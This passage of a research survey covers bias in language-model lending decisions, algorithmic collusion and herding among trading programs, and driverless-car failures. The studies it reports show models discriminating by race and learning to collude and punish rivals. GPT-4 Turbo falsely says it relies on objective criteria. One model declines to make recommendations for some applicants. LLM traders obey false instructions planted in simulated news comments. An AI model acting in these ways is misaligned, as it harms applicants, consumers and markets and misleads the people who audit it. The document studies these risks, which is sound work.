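where P(x | A) is the share of group A that lives in x. If the model adds 0.2 percentage points in one district and nothing elsewhere, and 70% of Black applicants but only 20% of white applicants live there, Black applicants pay 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.1 points more on average. The extra charge may reflect a real difference in risk, or only a pattern in old lending decisions. Deleting the address may change little, because names, universities and styles of writing can carry the same information.

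### The same application with a different race

Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer, and then fitted

y = β₁ × (credit score) + β₂ × (Black) + φ + u

where y is the model's answer, φ is a constant for each original application and u is random error. Since φ absorbs everything that the six versions share, β₂ measures the effect of race alone.

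GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and offered them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Both gaps were wider for applicants with weak credit. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 0.47 percentage points. A Black borrower with that score would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years on an average loan of $334,000.

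The team repeated the test with less direct clues to race, and with two different instructions added to the original prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.5 | 35 |
| Race, and an instruction to use no bias | None detected | 14 |
| Race, and an instruction to obey fair lending laws | About 2.6 | About 25 |
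| A typically Black or white name | 1.3 | 10 |
| The city with the largest or smallest Black share in its state | None detected | 6 |

Names and cities can also hint at wealth, but these prompts already included the applicant's income, debts and credit score, so wealth is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A difference in repayment doesn't explain the higher rates for applicants whose race was stated in the prompt either, because in a separate set of approved loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments about equally often.

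Seven other leading models available in mid-2024 also set higher rates for Black applicants, but their approvals varied more. Two models from Meta approved nearly everybody. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus made a recommendation for almost every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, often responding instead that race should not be a factor.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate, it replied that it relied on objective criteria. A lender therefore can't audit a model by asking it about its behaviour.

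### Does it help to tell the model to be unbiased?

The more effective of the two instructions, a single sentence before each question, removed the approval gap at every credit score and about 60% of the gap in interest rates. A lender could have discovered only by trying both that the other instruction, which referred to fair lending laws, was less effective.

Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, argue that such instructions are insufficient. They gave five openly available models 197 simulated mortgage applications. When the application stated the applicant's race, the models charged Black applicants 5 to 32 basis points more on average. When it instead named either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students, the gap was 1 to 16 basis points.

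For each model, the researchers then found a direction in its internal activity that separated Black from white applicants. They shifted the activity along that direction, much as OpenAI's researchers had weakened the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. This reduced the gaps by 33% on average and by about 70% in the best case.

The two papers reach different conclusions about instructions mainly because they use different standards. Bowen and colleagues look at the decisions, and by that standard the instruction largely works. Cook and Kazinnik look inside the model, where they find strong activity related to race, and worry that an instruction hides the bias without removing it. They base this on the internal activity and on how answers shift with small changes to the prompt, but they did not test the sentence that Bowen and colleagues used. They also studied different models, with 7 billion to 104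 billion parameters, so an instruction that works on GPT-4 Turbo might fail on theirs.

Neither remedy is complete. The instruction left a gap of 14 basis points, and the internal correction never made all the paired applications come out the same. Cook and Kazinnik also appear to have chosen the strength of each correction using the same applications on which they measured its effect, which probably makes the corrections look more effective than they would be on new applications. The instruction costs almost nothing and needs no access to the model's internals, so a lender has little reason not to use it, but should measure the gap again whenever the prompt or the model changes.

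### Equal approvals from a model that still encodes race

To test for hidden bias, Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name and gave them to Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name.

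The researchers then compared the model's internal activity for the two halves of each pair. If h_B and h_W are the activity at a given layer for the Black and the white name, the average difference is

μ = mean(h_B − h_W)

The length of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the final layer. To test whether this information could affect a decision, the team added α times μ to the activity for individual applicants. In some middle layers, an α of 40 turned almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with white names into refusals. Pushing in the opposite direction rarely turned refusals of applicants with Black names into approvals. In Qwen2.5, another model, decisions about applicants with Black names were easier to reverse, so knowing the pattern in one model would not have helped to predict it in the other.

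A push of that size is far stronger than any effect a name has in normal use. μ was only about 1% of the size of the activity in the layers where the researchers measured it, and they multiplied it by up to 40. The experiment is good evidence that the model's decisions can depend on race, but the equal approval rates are better evidence of how the model treats ordinary applicants under an ordinary prompt.

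But lenders change their prompts and fine-tune their models. Tripathy and Buckmann found that some prompt changes, or a little fine-tuning, could produce a large gap in approvals.

### Names on a bank statement

An AI assistant can treat loan applicants unequally even if it makes no lending decisions. Toles and colleagues built 188 test cases from questions that users had asked a real loan assistant. Some of the researchers work for the mortgage technology company Tidalwave, which helped fund the research. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists.

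In a separate test, they added a transfer to an applicant's bank statement, changed only the sender's name, and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. These are the average results for seven models with personal names:

| Sender's name | Share of transfers labelled foreign |
|---|---|
| English | 15.7% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% |
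| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in its own script | 92.4% |

The rate was 74.0% across all the non-English names in their usual script. Asking what "could be" foreign encouraged guessing, but the question was the same for English names, so its wording can't explain the gap. Models from Chinese companies also tended to label transfers from people with Chinese names as foreign.

The researchers counted labels and did not measure how many applicants a lender would refuse as a result. Delay is a more likely harm than refusal. If a woman's father in Chicago has a Chinese name and helps with her deposit, a loan officer might ask her for documents that nobody would request from a colleague called Smith. The gap between English and non-English names fell from 58.3 to 33.1 points when the researchers kept only the transactions in which the models rated their confidence highest.

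### Inherited bias and unforeseen behaviour

Bias that a model inherits from its training data is foreseeable. American mortgage lending has a long record of racial discrimination, and language models learn from text that describes and sometimes repeats that discrimination. A lender that finds a penalty for Black applicants in 2026 should have expected it, and the same is probably true of the foreign labels.

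The size and direction of a bias are much harder to predict. In Cook and Kazinnik's experiment, a model called Command R set interest rates 97 basis points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants when it received only their race and credit score. With a full application, it set them 23 basis points higher.

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), 18 models rated applications for a $10,000 consumer loan from 0 to 100. On average, the models rated Black applicants 0.94 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants, the opposite of the pattern in 2024. White men without degrees had the lowest average rating, 75.87, which was 2.94 points below that of Black women with degrees. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, rated Black applicants lower than white applicants.

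These differences are small, and Chupilkin set no cut-off for approval, so nobody can tell how many applicants they would affect. The reversal may come from newer training methods, but the type of loan and the prompt also changed, and Chupilkin does not settle on a cause. A lender that had added a fixed correction for the older bias could now be making a newer one worse.

### Accurate models that disagree about individuals

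A decision can also be arbitrary without favouring any group. Suppose two models predict whether each of 1,000 applicants would repay a loan, and each is right about 900 of them. There are only two possible answers, so the models disagree about an applicant exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. Each model makes 100 errors, which gives

disagreements = 100 + 100 − 2 × (errors they share)

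If two models each misjudge 100 of the same 1,000 loan applicants and share no errors, they disagree about 200 applicants. If their errors are independent, they will share about 10 and disagree about 180. Accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer either model, but its choice could determine the answer for up to one applicant in five. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) uses the term for equally accurate models that make conflicting predictions about the same person. Predictive multiplicity results from underspecification, which also made equally good kidney models raise alarms at different times.

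One of the two models is right about each disputed applicant, but an applicant who is refused cannot find out which. The test of the prediction is whether the person repays, and somebody without a loan has nothing to repay. The lender's records can be used to estimate

P(repays | application, approved)

but they contain nothing from which to calculate the same probability for people it refused. Bowen and colleagues faced this limit too, since their repayment data covered only loans that lenders had approved.

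If a refused applicant borrows from another lender, the outcome may not show whether the refusal was right, because a higher interest rate can itself cause a borrower to default. If many lenders use the same model, the applicant may not be able to get an independent decision elsewhere. The first lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of them but learn how often such people repay on average. That average still would not show whether the decision was right for any particular refused applicant.

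Even a single model can give one person different answers. Priest studied complaints from customers of American financial companies, which are not loan applications but also require a decision based on written text. Two language models rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social positions, with instructions to keep every fact. Each model then used its own rewrites to decide whether the customer should receive money, some other remedy or nothing.

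The chance of receiving money differed by no more than half a percentage point between groups. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% with GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases, and random awards at that rate would have differed between versions about 16% of the time. Some rewrites had changed a fact by mistake, but removing the suspect rewrites from a sample of 40 complaints hardly reduced the disagreement.

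Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision. The rewriting reduced GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education levels and between social positions by about 90%, but had no detectable effect on how often individual decisions changed. A lender that checks only group averages would miss this instability, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Are automated lenders fairer than people?

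A lender that avoids models has to rely on loan officers, who can also discriminate. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority applicants had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same loan officer at the same bank. The gap in access was smaller where lenders used automated underwriting, although the gap in borrowing costs was slightly larger. These are only associations, since lenders that automate may also differ in other ways.

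Automation may also have less discrimination to remove than people once thought. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that differences in applicants' risk explain most of the racial gap in refusals, and that risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of the remaining one to two percentage points. Automated systems that did not use race still approved minority applicants less often, and these applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. A model that applies the same rule to everybody can therefore prevent unequal treatment by loan officers and still produce unequal results. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending*, which covers online lenders, banks and credit unions from 2018 to 2023, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers consistently received worse terms than white borrowers.

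Most of this evidence concerns conventional automated systems, but Bowen and colleagues found one encouraging result for language models. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the details of 1,000 approved mortgages, with real credit scores and no information about race. Its suggested interest rates were close to those of real lenders, and the racial gap in those rates disappeared once the researchers accounted for credit risk. When they added the borrower's race to the prompt, the gap came back. A lender could therefore make a model fairer by removing names and other clues to race before the model reads an application. This is easy on a standard form but much harder on a bank statement, which lists everybody who has sent the applicant money.

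## Can trading programs harm a market without being told to?

A trading program responds to prices that other trading programs have just moved, whereas a credit model assesses one applicant at a time. In the flash crash of May 2010, American markets briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) summarises evidence that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not trigger the crash but made it worse as other offers to trade became scarce. A rule such as "sell when the price falls quickly" can protect a single firm, but when many programs follow similar rules, each sale lowers the price and triggers further sales.

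Programs that learn by trial and error can also develop harmful rules that nobody wrote. Researchers worry mainly that these programs will keep prices or profits too high, and that many of them will buy or sell at the same moment.

### Learning to keep prices high

In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs can do this in a simulated market. Competition law targets agreements between people, so it may not apply to tacit collusion.

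In their game, two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, over and over again. A firm that charges more than its rival loses customers gradually, not all at once. Each firm leaves its pricing to a program that uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning based on a table of estimates. Q(s, a) is the estimated value, now and in future, of charging price a when the previous prices were s. After each period the program updates the estimate for the price it chose:

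Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the table for the next choice. The learning rate α controls how far one result moves the estimate, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often as training goes on.

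The term with δ makes collusion possible. Suppose each firm earns 5 per period at a high price and δ is 0.95. If the high price lasts, keeping it is worth 5 + 0.95 × 100 = 100. A firm that undercuts its rival might earn 7 immediately, but if the rival then cuts its own price, the firm's position in the next period may be worth only 96. Undercutting is then worth 7 + 0.95 × 96 = 98.2, so the program learns to leave the price high.

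Economists measure the outcome by comparing profits with two benchmarks:

profit index = (achieved profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each firm would earn 100 under competition and 150 under a monopoly, and actually earns 143, it gains 43 of a possible 50 in extra profit, so the index is 43/50 = 0.86. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) got an index of 0.86 when they ran Q-learning programs in Calvano's game.

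Firms can also charge too much by mistake, so a high index does not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price and watched how the other responded. It retaliated with a cut of its own, and both then gradually moved back towards high prices. In Tran and Yu's version, the rival's cut was 1.3 times as large as the original one. At that rate, if both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, the other drops to about 1.58. A firm maximising only its current profit would match just 29 to 44% of the cut. The program that had undercut its rival ended up worse off.

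Nobody had programmed the retaliation or told the programs to cooperate. Their designers set profit as the goal, and punishing a rival turned out to be profitable. The result has been well known since 2020, so firms can now foresee this behaviour.

### Two routes to collusion in trading

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) took the question to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. There, traders collude by holding back their orders. Tran and Yu use a standard model that shows why this pays. Two informed traders know how far an asset's true value, v, lies from its current price, and they place orders x₁ and x₂. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, and their combined order u is random, with an average of zero. A market maker sees only the total and moves the price by

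p = λ(x₁ + x₂ + u)

Each informed trader then earns v − p on every unit it orders. With v = 1 and λ = 0.47, the average results are:

| Behaviour | Orders | Price movement | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.24 and 0.24 |
| Both hold back | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 and 0.27 |
| One holds back, the other takes advantage | 0.53 and 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.20 and 0.30 |

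When both traders keep their orders small, the price moves only halfway to the asset's true value instead of two thirds of the way, so it is a less accurate guide for everyone else. But each trader could earn more by placing a larger order while the other's stays small, so both will keep their orders small only if something deters them from placing larger ones.

Dou and colleagues found that trading programs can harm a market without being told to, by retaliating against each other when there is little random trading. Under those conditions, a program can detect from the price that its rival has ordered more, and it responds by trading more aggressively.

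In noisier markets, they found that a shared learning error has a similar effect. A large order sometimes loses money through bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops choosing them, so it never gathers the results that would correct the estimate. Small orders lose less to bad luck, so the program is more likely to keep choosing them. If every program makes this error, they all trade too cautiously and their profits rise, even though none is responding to the others.

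Tran and Yu clearly reproduced the learning error. Their programs cut orders 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. When one program ordered more, it profited and its rival did not react. Programs that ignored future profit cut orders even further, so the prospect of retaliation cannot have caused the cuts. The cuts disappeared when the researchers also updated the estimates for orders that the program had not placed. With little noise, a rival did respond to larger orders, but too weakly to make them unprofitable. The experiments therefore support the learning error over retaliation as the explanation, at least for Q-learning in trading.

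### Retaliation in share sales and electricity

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) did find effective retaliation, in an experiment with a more modern kind of learning program. Selling a large holding all at once pushes the price down, so programs usually spread the sale over time. In the experiment, two programs each sold 100 units in ten steps, starting from a price of 10. Every unit sold lowered the price in that step by 0.002 and all later prices by 0.001, for both sellers. Competition encourages each program to sell early, before the other has pushed the price down.

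The researchers trained ten pairs of programs. In every pair, both programs learned to sell less in the opening steps than competing traders would, and both got better prices as a result. The researchers then forced one program to make a different first sale, which would have been profitable if the other had not reacted. The other program had access to the price but not to its opponent's trades, and it sold faster over the next four steps. In all 10,000 paired tests, the first program lost more from this reaction than it had gained. The retaliating program lost almost nothing, whereas firms in a price war usually reduce their own profits too.

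However, Koulouris and Campajola used only two traders and tested only one kind of deviation, and the price hardly moved except when the traders sold. In a real market, it would be much harder for a program to tell a rival's sale from random price movements, and Dou and colleagues' results suggest that retaliation then becomes less important.

The evidence from electricity markets is more mixed. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained bidding programs for four power stations in 18 versions of a simulated market. They picked three versions that looked suspicious and made one station bid for the highest immediate profit. In two, rivals lowered their bids, which reduced that station's profit, and later raised them again. In the third, prices were also above the competitive level, but the rivals did not retaliate. The researchers attribute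 those prices to the limited capacity of the power lines, which leaves some places with few possible suppliers.

They also retrained the programs with almost no memory and little weight on future profit. Retaliation disappeared, but the bids stayed about as high overall. So even in the two versions that looked like collusion, part of the high price came from the network, and a regulator who prevented retaliation would not have brought prices down to the competitive level. The training was also somewhat unrealistic, because the part of each program that judged its progress could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not normally share.

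### Do language models form cartels?

Language models can reach similar outcomes without any further training. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of them run firms, repeatedly deciding how much of several goods to produce. They looked for signs that the firms had divided the market, each concentrating on different goods, and found severe collusion in 50% of 90 runs. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. When separate software monitored the market and imposed penalties under published rules, the rate of severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

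These figures describe outcomes, and Tran and Yu argue that outcomes cannot show whether any mechanism sustains a cartel. They copy a simulated market while it is running, force one firm in the copy to cut its price, and use the same random numbers in both markets. Any difference in the rival's behaviour between the two must come from the price cut, apart from small inconsistencies in how the models run.

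Of the nine models the researchers prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 retaliated, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Much of the other models' pricing seems to have come from crude habits. When they multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which should make no difference to a firm's strategy, relative prices changed in six of seven cases. Models other than GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote about price wars or retaliation but never carried them out, so their written reasoning was also a poor guide to their behaviour.

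Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models against different rivals:

- Against copies of itself, a model learned to add a fixed amount to its costs and ignore its rival. Its prices were close to the competitive level.
- Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high. Two copies of this model both charged about twice their costs, but neither responded when the other undercut it.
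- Against a rival that often undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. Two copies could also settle at about twice their costs, and in four of nine training runs they made a 10% cut unprofitable.

The last of these cartels was fragile. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and in two of the nine runs the copies undercut each other until the high prices collapsed. The models were also very small by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might learn to retaliate more effectively. Tran and Yu warn that their results are not evidence that deployed trading systems are safe.

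Customers pay the same high price whether or not the firms would retaliate against a price cut, but retaliation is likely to make that price last longer. Without it, a single competitor with a better program can profit by undercutting the others, and the high price may not survive. Retaliation would discourage that competitor, so a regulator would have more reason to intervene.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

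Herding means that traders follow the actions of others in place of their own information. It can be sensible for each trader and still mislead the market. Suppose that an asset is equally likely to be good or bad, that each trader receives a private hint which is right 70% of the time, and that the price does not change. The first two traders buy because their hints are favourable. A third trader with an unfavourable hint has two hints for the asset and one against, so the odds that it is good are

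(0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3

The chance that the asset is good is therefore still 70%, and the trader should buy. Every later trader is in the same position, so a thousand people may buy because of two hints, both of which could be wrong.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They used four models to repeat a laboratory experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded on private hints while seeing what others did. Across different versions of the experiment, the models acted on their own information in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for the people. The models traded based on other traders' actions in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the people, and when they did, they went against the crowd.

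This suggests that language models could make some price bubbles less likely. But Hansen and Lee found that the models relied too heavily on their own information and missed profits as a result. The researchers could get the models to herd when it was profitable by adding guidance on how to maximise profit, as a bank might, though the models remained reluctant. The models also made very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad. All four models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

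In many investment funds, investors can take their money out early, which may force the fund to sell assets at a loss. Each investor therefore has more reason to leave if others are leaving. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, replaced the investors in a model of such a fund with either Q-learning programs or language models, and found that the two kinds of program posed different dangers.

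The Q-learning programs tended to act together. When the fund's investment might fail, they withdrew too often, even when staying would have paid better. The cause resembles the learning error in Dou and colleagues' markets. Suppose withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 1.25 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, which is 1.125 on average. A program that has learned this average, with a learning rate of 0.2, lowers its estimate to 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.90 after one failure. It then withdraws, and its estimate stays too low unless it happens to try staying again. This excessive caution drains the fund, whereas in Dou and colleagues' markets it raised the traders' profits.

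The language models calculated the average return and were largely unaffected by the risk of failure. Their weakness appeared when the fund was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, so the best choice depended on what others would do. Copies of the same model with the same prompt then formed different expectations, and some withdrew while others stayed. This may be less damaging than a mass withdrawal but is hard for a fund manager to predict. When each copy received a slightly different private signal about the fund, their decisions became more consistent.

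### Acting alike without copying

Traders can act alike without copying each other. If they use similar models and read the same news, they may all sell at once. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave this possibility out of their experiment.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's answers that a gap between the asset's price and its true value could explain. The remaining parts were correlated between models, more strongly for models with better general test scores. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

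If σ² is the variance of this remainder for one model, ρ is the average correlation between models and N is the number of traders, then

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. With 100 traders, the variance would be about 0.0002 if they were independent. With this correlation it would be just above 0.010, and adding more traders would not bring it below 0.010.

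The remainder is not all error, because it includes any shared reaction to price trends or analysts' opinions, and some of those reactions may be sensible. The link with ability is less certain than its statistical significance suggests, because it rests on 21 pairs made from only seven models.

Trading alike helped the market when the language models had good information. In a simulated market, the researchers moved an asset's true value from 100 to 120 and then down to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

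The researchers then added eight false comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

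The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they obey instructions in a news feed. Such obedience is still a danger for any firm whose agent reads the news. Each simulated market contained only one kind of language model, and the researchers tried only three kinds. Three kinds are too few to show that more capable models do more damage when the information is bad.

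Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, found that using a mixture of models may not reduce the danger, because the models present in a market are not always the ones that trade. Their simulated markets had 15 traders, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The Mistral traders traded at 14.0% of opportunities when an announcement of job cuts gave only the facts, and at 74.7% when it also included an explanation. With the explanation, they placed 57.4% of the orders, although they were a third of the traders, and the market's orders overall switched from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

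A different announcement, about issuing shares to raise money, changed which models traded but hardly changed the balance of orders, because the models' reactions cancelled out. In a larger test with six new events, the researchers added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion without changing the facts. On average this shifted 21% of trading decisions from one family to another, or 14% with different wording. All three models were small, and nobody could have predicted from the event alone which family would gain. Counting the models in use is therefore a poor way to check whether a market's orders will be diverse.

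### Evidence from real markets

The experiments on collusion and herding described here all took place in a laboratory or a simulated market, but the flash crash happened in a real one. Aldridge also cites research that algorithmic trading benefited real markets by narrowing the gap between buying and selling prices and making quoted prices more informative. Programs also compete outside finance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to evidence that automated pricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, but this does not show that the programs collude.

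Collusion and herding are both hard to identify in a real market. Tran and Yu's test needs an identical copy of the market in which one firm behaves differently, and a real stock exchange can't be copied with all its traders. If many funds sell at once, they may be imitating each other or reacting independently to the same news. Real markets also have traders who adapt and rules such as trading halts, so the effects could be weaker or stronger than in simulations.

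In April 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee published a letter in which the Bank of England rejected the committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations and scenario analysis with a focus on herding, and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading.

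At a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, urged central banks to adapt quickly to the effects of AI agents on cyber risk, markets and payments (*Agents of change*, 2026). She warned that agents with similar training and data could "amplify volatility in stress" by reacting to a shock in the same way (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). She proposed no specific rules.

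The Bank had said for years that existing rules were sufficient. But in a speech covered for Reuters by Seers (2026), Breeden said that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to oversee everything an agent does. MLex's *Regulators should check whether current rules are fit for AI* (2026) reports that she considered AI-assisted cyberattacks, rather than herding, the most urgent danger.

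## What have driverless cars done that their makers did not foresee?

Most of the evidence about trading programs comes from simulations, but driverless cars have carried the public for years, and American regulators publish many details of what goes wrong. Much of this record concerns Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through roadworks, although nobody programmed them to. Engineers could have foreseen nearly all of these situations.

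### How a driverless car chooses its path

Driverless cars traditionally divide the work into three stages. Perception software turns the data from cameras, radar and lidar into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction software estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds. Planning software then compares the paths the car could take, for example by giving each one a penalty such as

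penalty = a × (collision risk) + b × (traffic rules broken) + c × (delay)

and choosing the path with the lowest. The car repeats all this many times a second. The weights a, b and c matter a great deal, because a car that puts too much weight on delay will break rules to avoid waiting.

Some developers train a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software to this design in 2024. Such a network can learn habits from human drivers that would be hard to write down as rules, but an engineer investigating an accident may have no list of detected objects, or separate prediction of how they will move, to check.

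### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did:

1. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle.
2. It then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road.
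3. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent but held back for a second. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless emergency braking after false alarms.
4. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone and reacted too late.

Uber had also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, so that the two systems would not interfere. Uber had a reason for each choice, but together the choices left an inattentive operator as the only protection. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. It also found that Uber's system was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

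In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull out of traffic before stopping, so it moved off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that a side camera had captured her legs, but the software had not tracked them.

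Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a minor collision. The rule caused harm because the software's model of the world did not match reality, a problem that Leveson blames for many accidents. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in 2024.

### School buses

American drivers must usually wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after slowing or stopping for these buses.

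Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With this change, the software sometimes wrongly determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

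Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was an instruction to pass a school bus. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so an engineer who reviewed only the feature could have relied on its good record.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the school bus passing problem on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It linked 12 citations to the behaviour but no collisions. The Austin school district in Texas described one case in which a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*).

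The update did not end the violations. The Austin district reported five more in November and asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo refused and claimed that its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. Some of the five cars may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain what happened in 2026.

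On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. It then checked with a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars in unclear situations, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered.

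On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

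### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove in (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The failure was in how the car responded to the water it had detected. Waymo does not explain why its cars might slow but not stop on faster roads. Its engineers may have wanted to avoid stopping in fast traffic, which is itself dangerous.

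Another empty Waymo had already had to be pulled from high water on 4 April, Traffic Technology Today reports. After the second case, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and narrowed their operating domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and times in which a driverless car is approved to drive. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This reduced the danger but did not teach the cars what to do when they reached floodwater. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

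### Roadworks and closed lanes

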